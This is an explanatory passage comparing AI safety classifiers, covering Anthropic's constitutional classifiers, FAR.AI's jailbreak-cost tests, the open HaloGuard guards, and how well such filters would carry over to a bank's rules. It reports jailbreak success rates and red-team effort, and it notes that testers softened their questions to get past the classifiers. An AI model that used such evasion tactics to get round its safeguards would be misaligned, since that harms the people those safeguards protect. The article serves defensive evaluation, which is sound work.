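Here the classifiers did far more than refusal training. The comparison somewhat understates the effect of refusal training, because participants wrote these prompts to get past the classifiers and often softened the questions, which makes a model less likely to refuse. In the automated test, which avoids part of this problem, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Both results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may refuse more attacks without classifiers, so it is unknown how much the classifiers contributed to Claude Fable 5's result.

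Account bans probably explain little of the gap. Anthropic's public test had no bans or updates, and the classifiers still withstood attacks for five days. FAR.AI's prices include only the cost of using the models, not of replacing banned accounts, so a real attack on any of the four could cost more than the table shows.

All of these defences require the company to run the model itself. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that a developer can't patch copies people have already downloaded.

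### An open and much smaller version

Anthropic doesn't release its classifiers, but *HaloGuard 1.0* applies a similar method to two guards that anyone can download, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Its developers generated 1.26 million training prompts from a written constitution. Of these, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a prohibited subject, and 17% cover everyday topics. Language models imitated the length and tone of real prompts so that the guards wouldn't learn to recognise artificial writing. The developers also applied the same disguises and role-play settings to harmful and harmless prompts, so that neither a disguise nor a role-play setting would indicate harm by itself.

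Training took 8 hours for the smaller guard and 31 hours for the larger one, on two data-centre graphics chips. The smaller guard had an average F1 score of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, and the larger one had 92.1. The best of the other open guards, PolyGuard-Qwen, scored 87.0 with 7 billion parameters, and ShieldGemma scored 70 with 27 billion.

Part of this lead may come from familiarity with the benchmarks. The developers modeled their own examples on the training portions of several benchmarks, including WildGuard and ToxicChat, and HaloGuard's largest gains over the best competing scores were on those two. HaloGuard also led on OpenAI's moderation set, which isn't among the listed sources, by 2.7 points with the smaller guard and 6.4 with the larger. The method therefore seems to work in a small model, though the average probably overstates its advantage on unfamiliar prompts.

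HaloGuard's error rates are much higher than those of Anthropic's system. On the benchmarks, the smaller guard blocks 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. The developers give two pairs of figures for the larger guard, 4.7% and 7.7% in one table and 3.5% and 9.6% in another. Benchmarks contain more borderline prompts than ordinary traffic does, so these rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%. HaloGuard also covers 29 areas of harm, from weapons to defamation, and reads only the prompt.

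Nobody has published a test of HaloGuard like Anthropic's, in which hundreds of people were paid to try to break the system. HaloGuard's developers describe a programme of continuous automated attacks but have not yet shown how much the guard improves from one round to the next. HaloGuard is good evidence for generating training data from written rules, but it provides little evidence about how a small guard would fare against a determined attacker.

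### Weapons questions and business rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have succeeded with a few severe harms that are unusually easy to define. Half of FAR.AI's requests ask for technical information with little or no legitimate use, and the other half make a harmful purpose obvious. For the first half, the researchers excluded requests that would be harmless without their stated purpose. Even so, the experts who reviewed those requests disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary industry. Almost everything covered by the bank's rule against personal recommendations overlaps with ordinary requests in a similar way.

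A filter also has more than one chance to stop a weapons project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker needs detailed help with every step and has a 60% chance of getting it each time. With ten independent steps, the attacker gets all the help in only 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of cases, though retrying failed steps would raise that figure. At the bank, where a single answer can be a violation, the same filter would fail 60% of the time.

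False alarms also affect different people. Suppose a strict filter wrongly blocks 5% of the permitted questions close to its subject. If 1% of a general chatbot's traffic concerns sensitive chemistry, the filter blocks 0.05% of all prompts. If 8% of the bank's traffic concerns investments, it blocks 0.4%, and those questions come from the customers the bank most wants to help. Sharma and colleagues saw the same pattern, as refusals rose more noticeably among chemistry questions than in general traffic.

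Strong protection in one subject doesn't automatically extend to others. In the tests Davies describes, breaking a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies have concentrated their work on biological weapons and hacking, and a bank would have to pay for similar work on its own rules. Anthropic paid out about $95,000 in its first reward programme and $55,000 after the public test. Testers spent 1,736 hours on the successor, about a year's work for one person. A bank faces less determined attackers and can tolerate more misses, so it could test less, but it would have to test again each time its rules changed.
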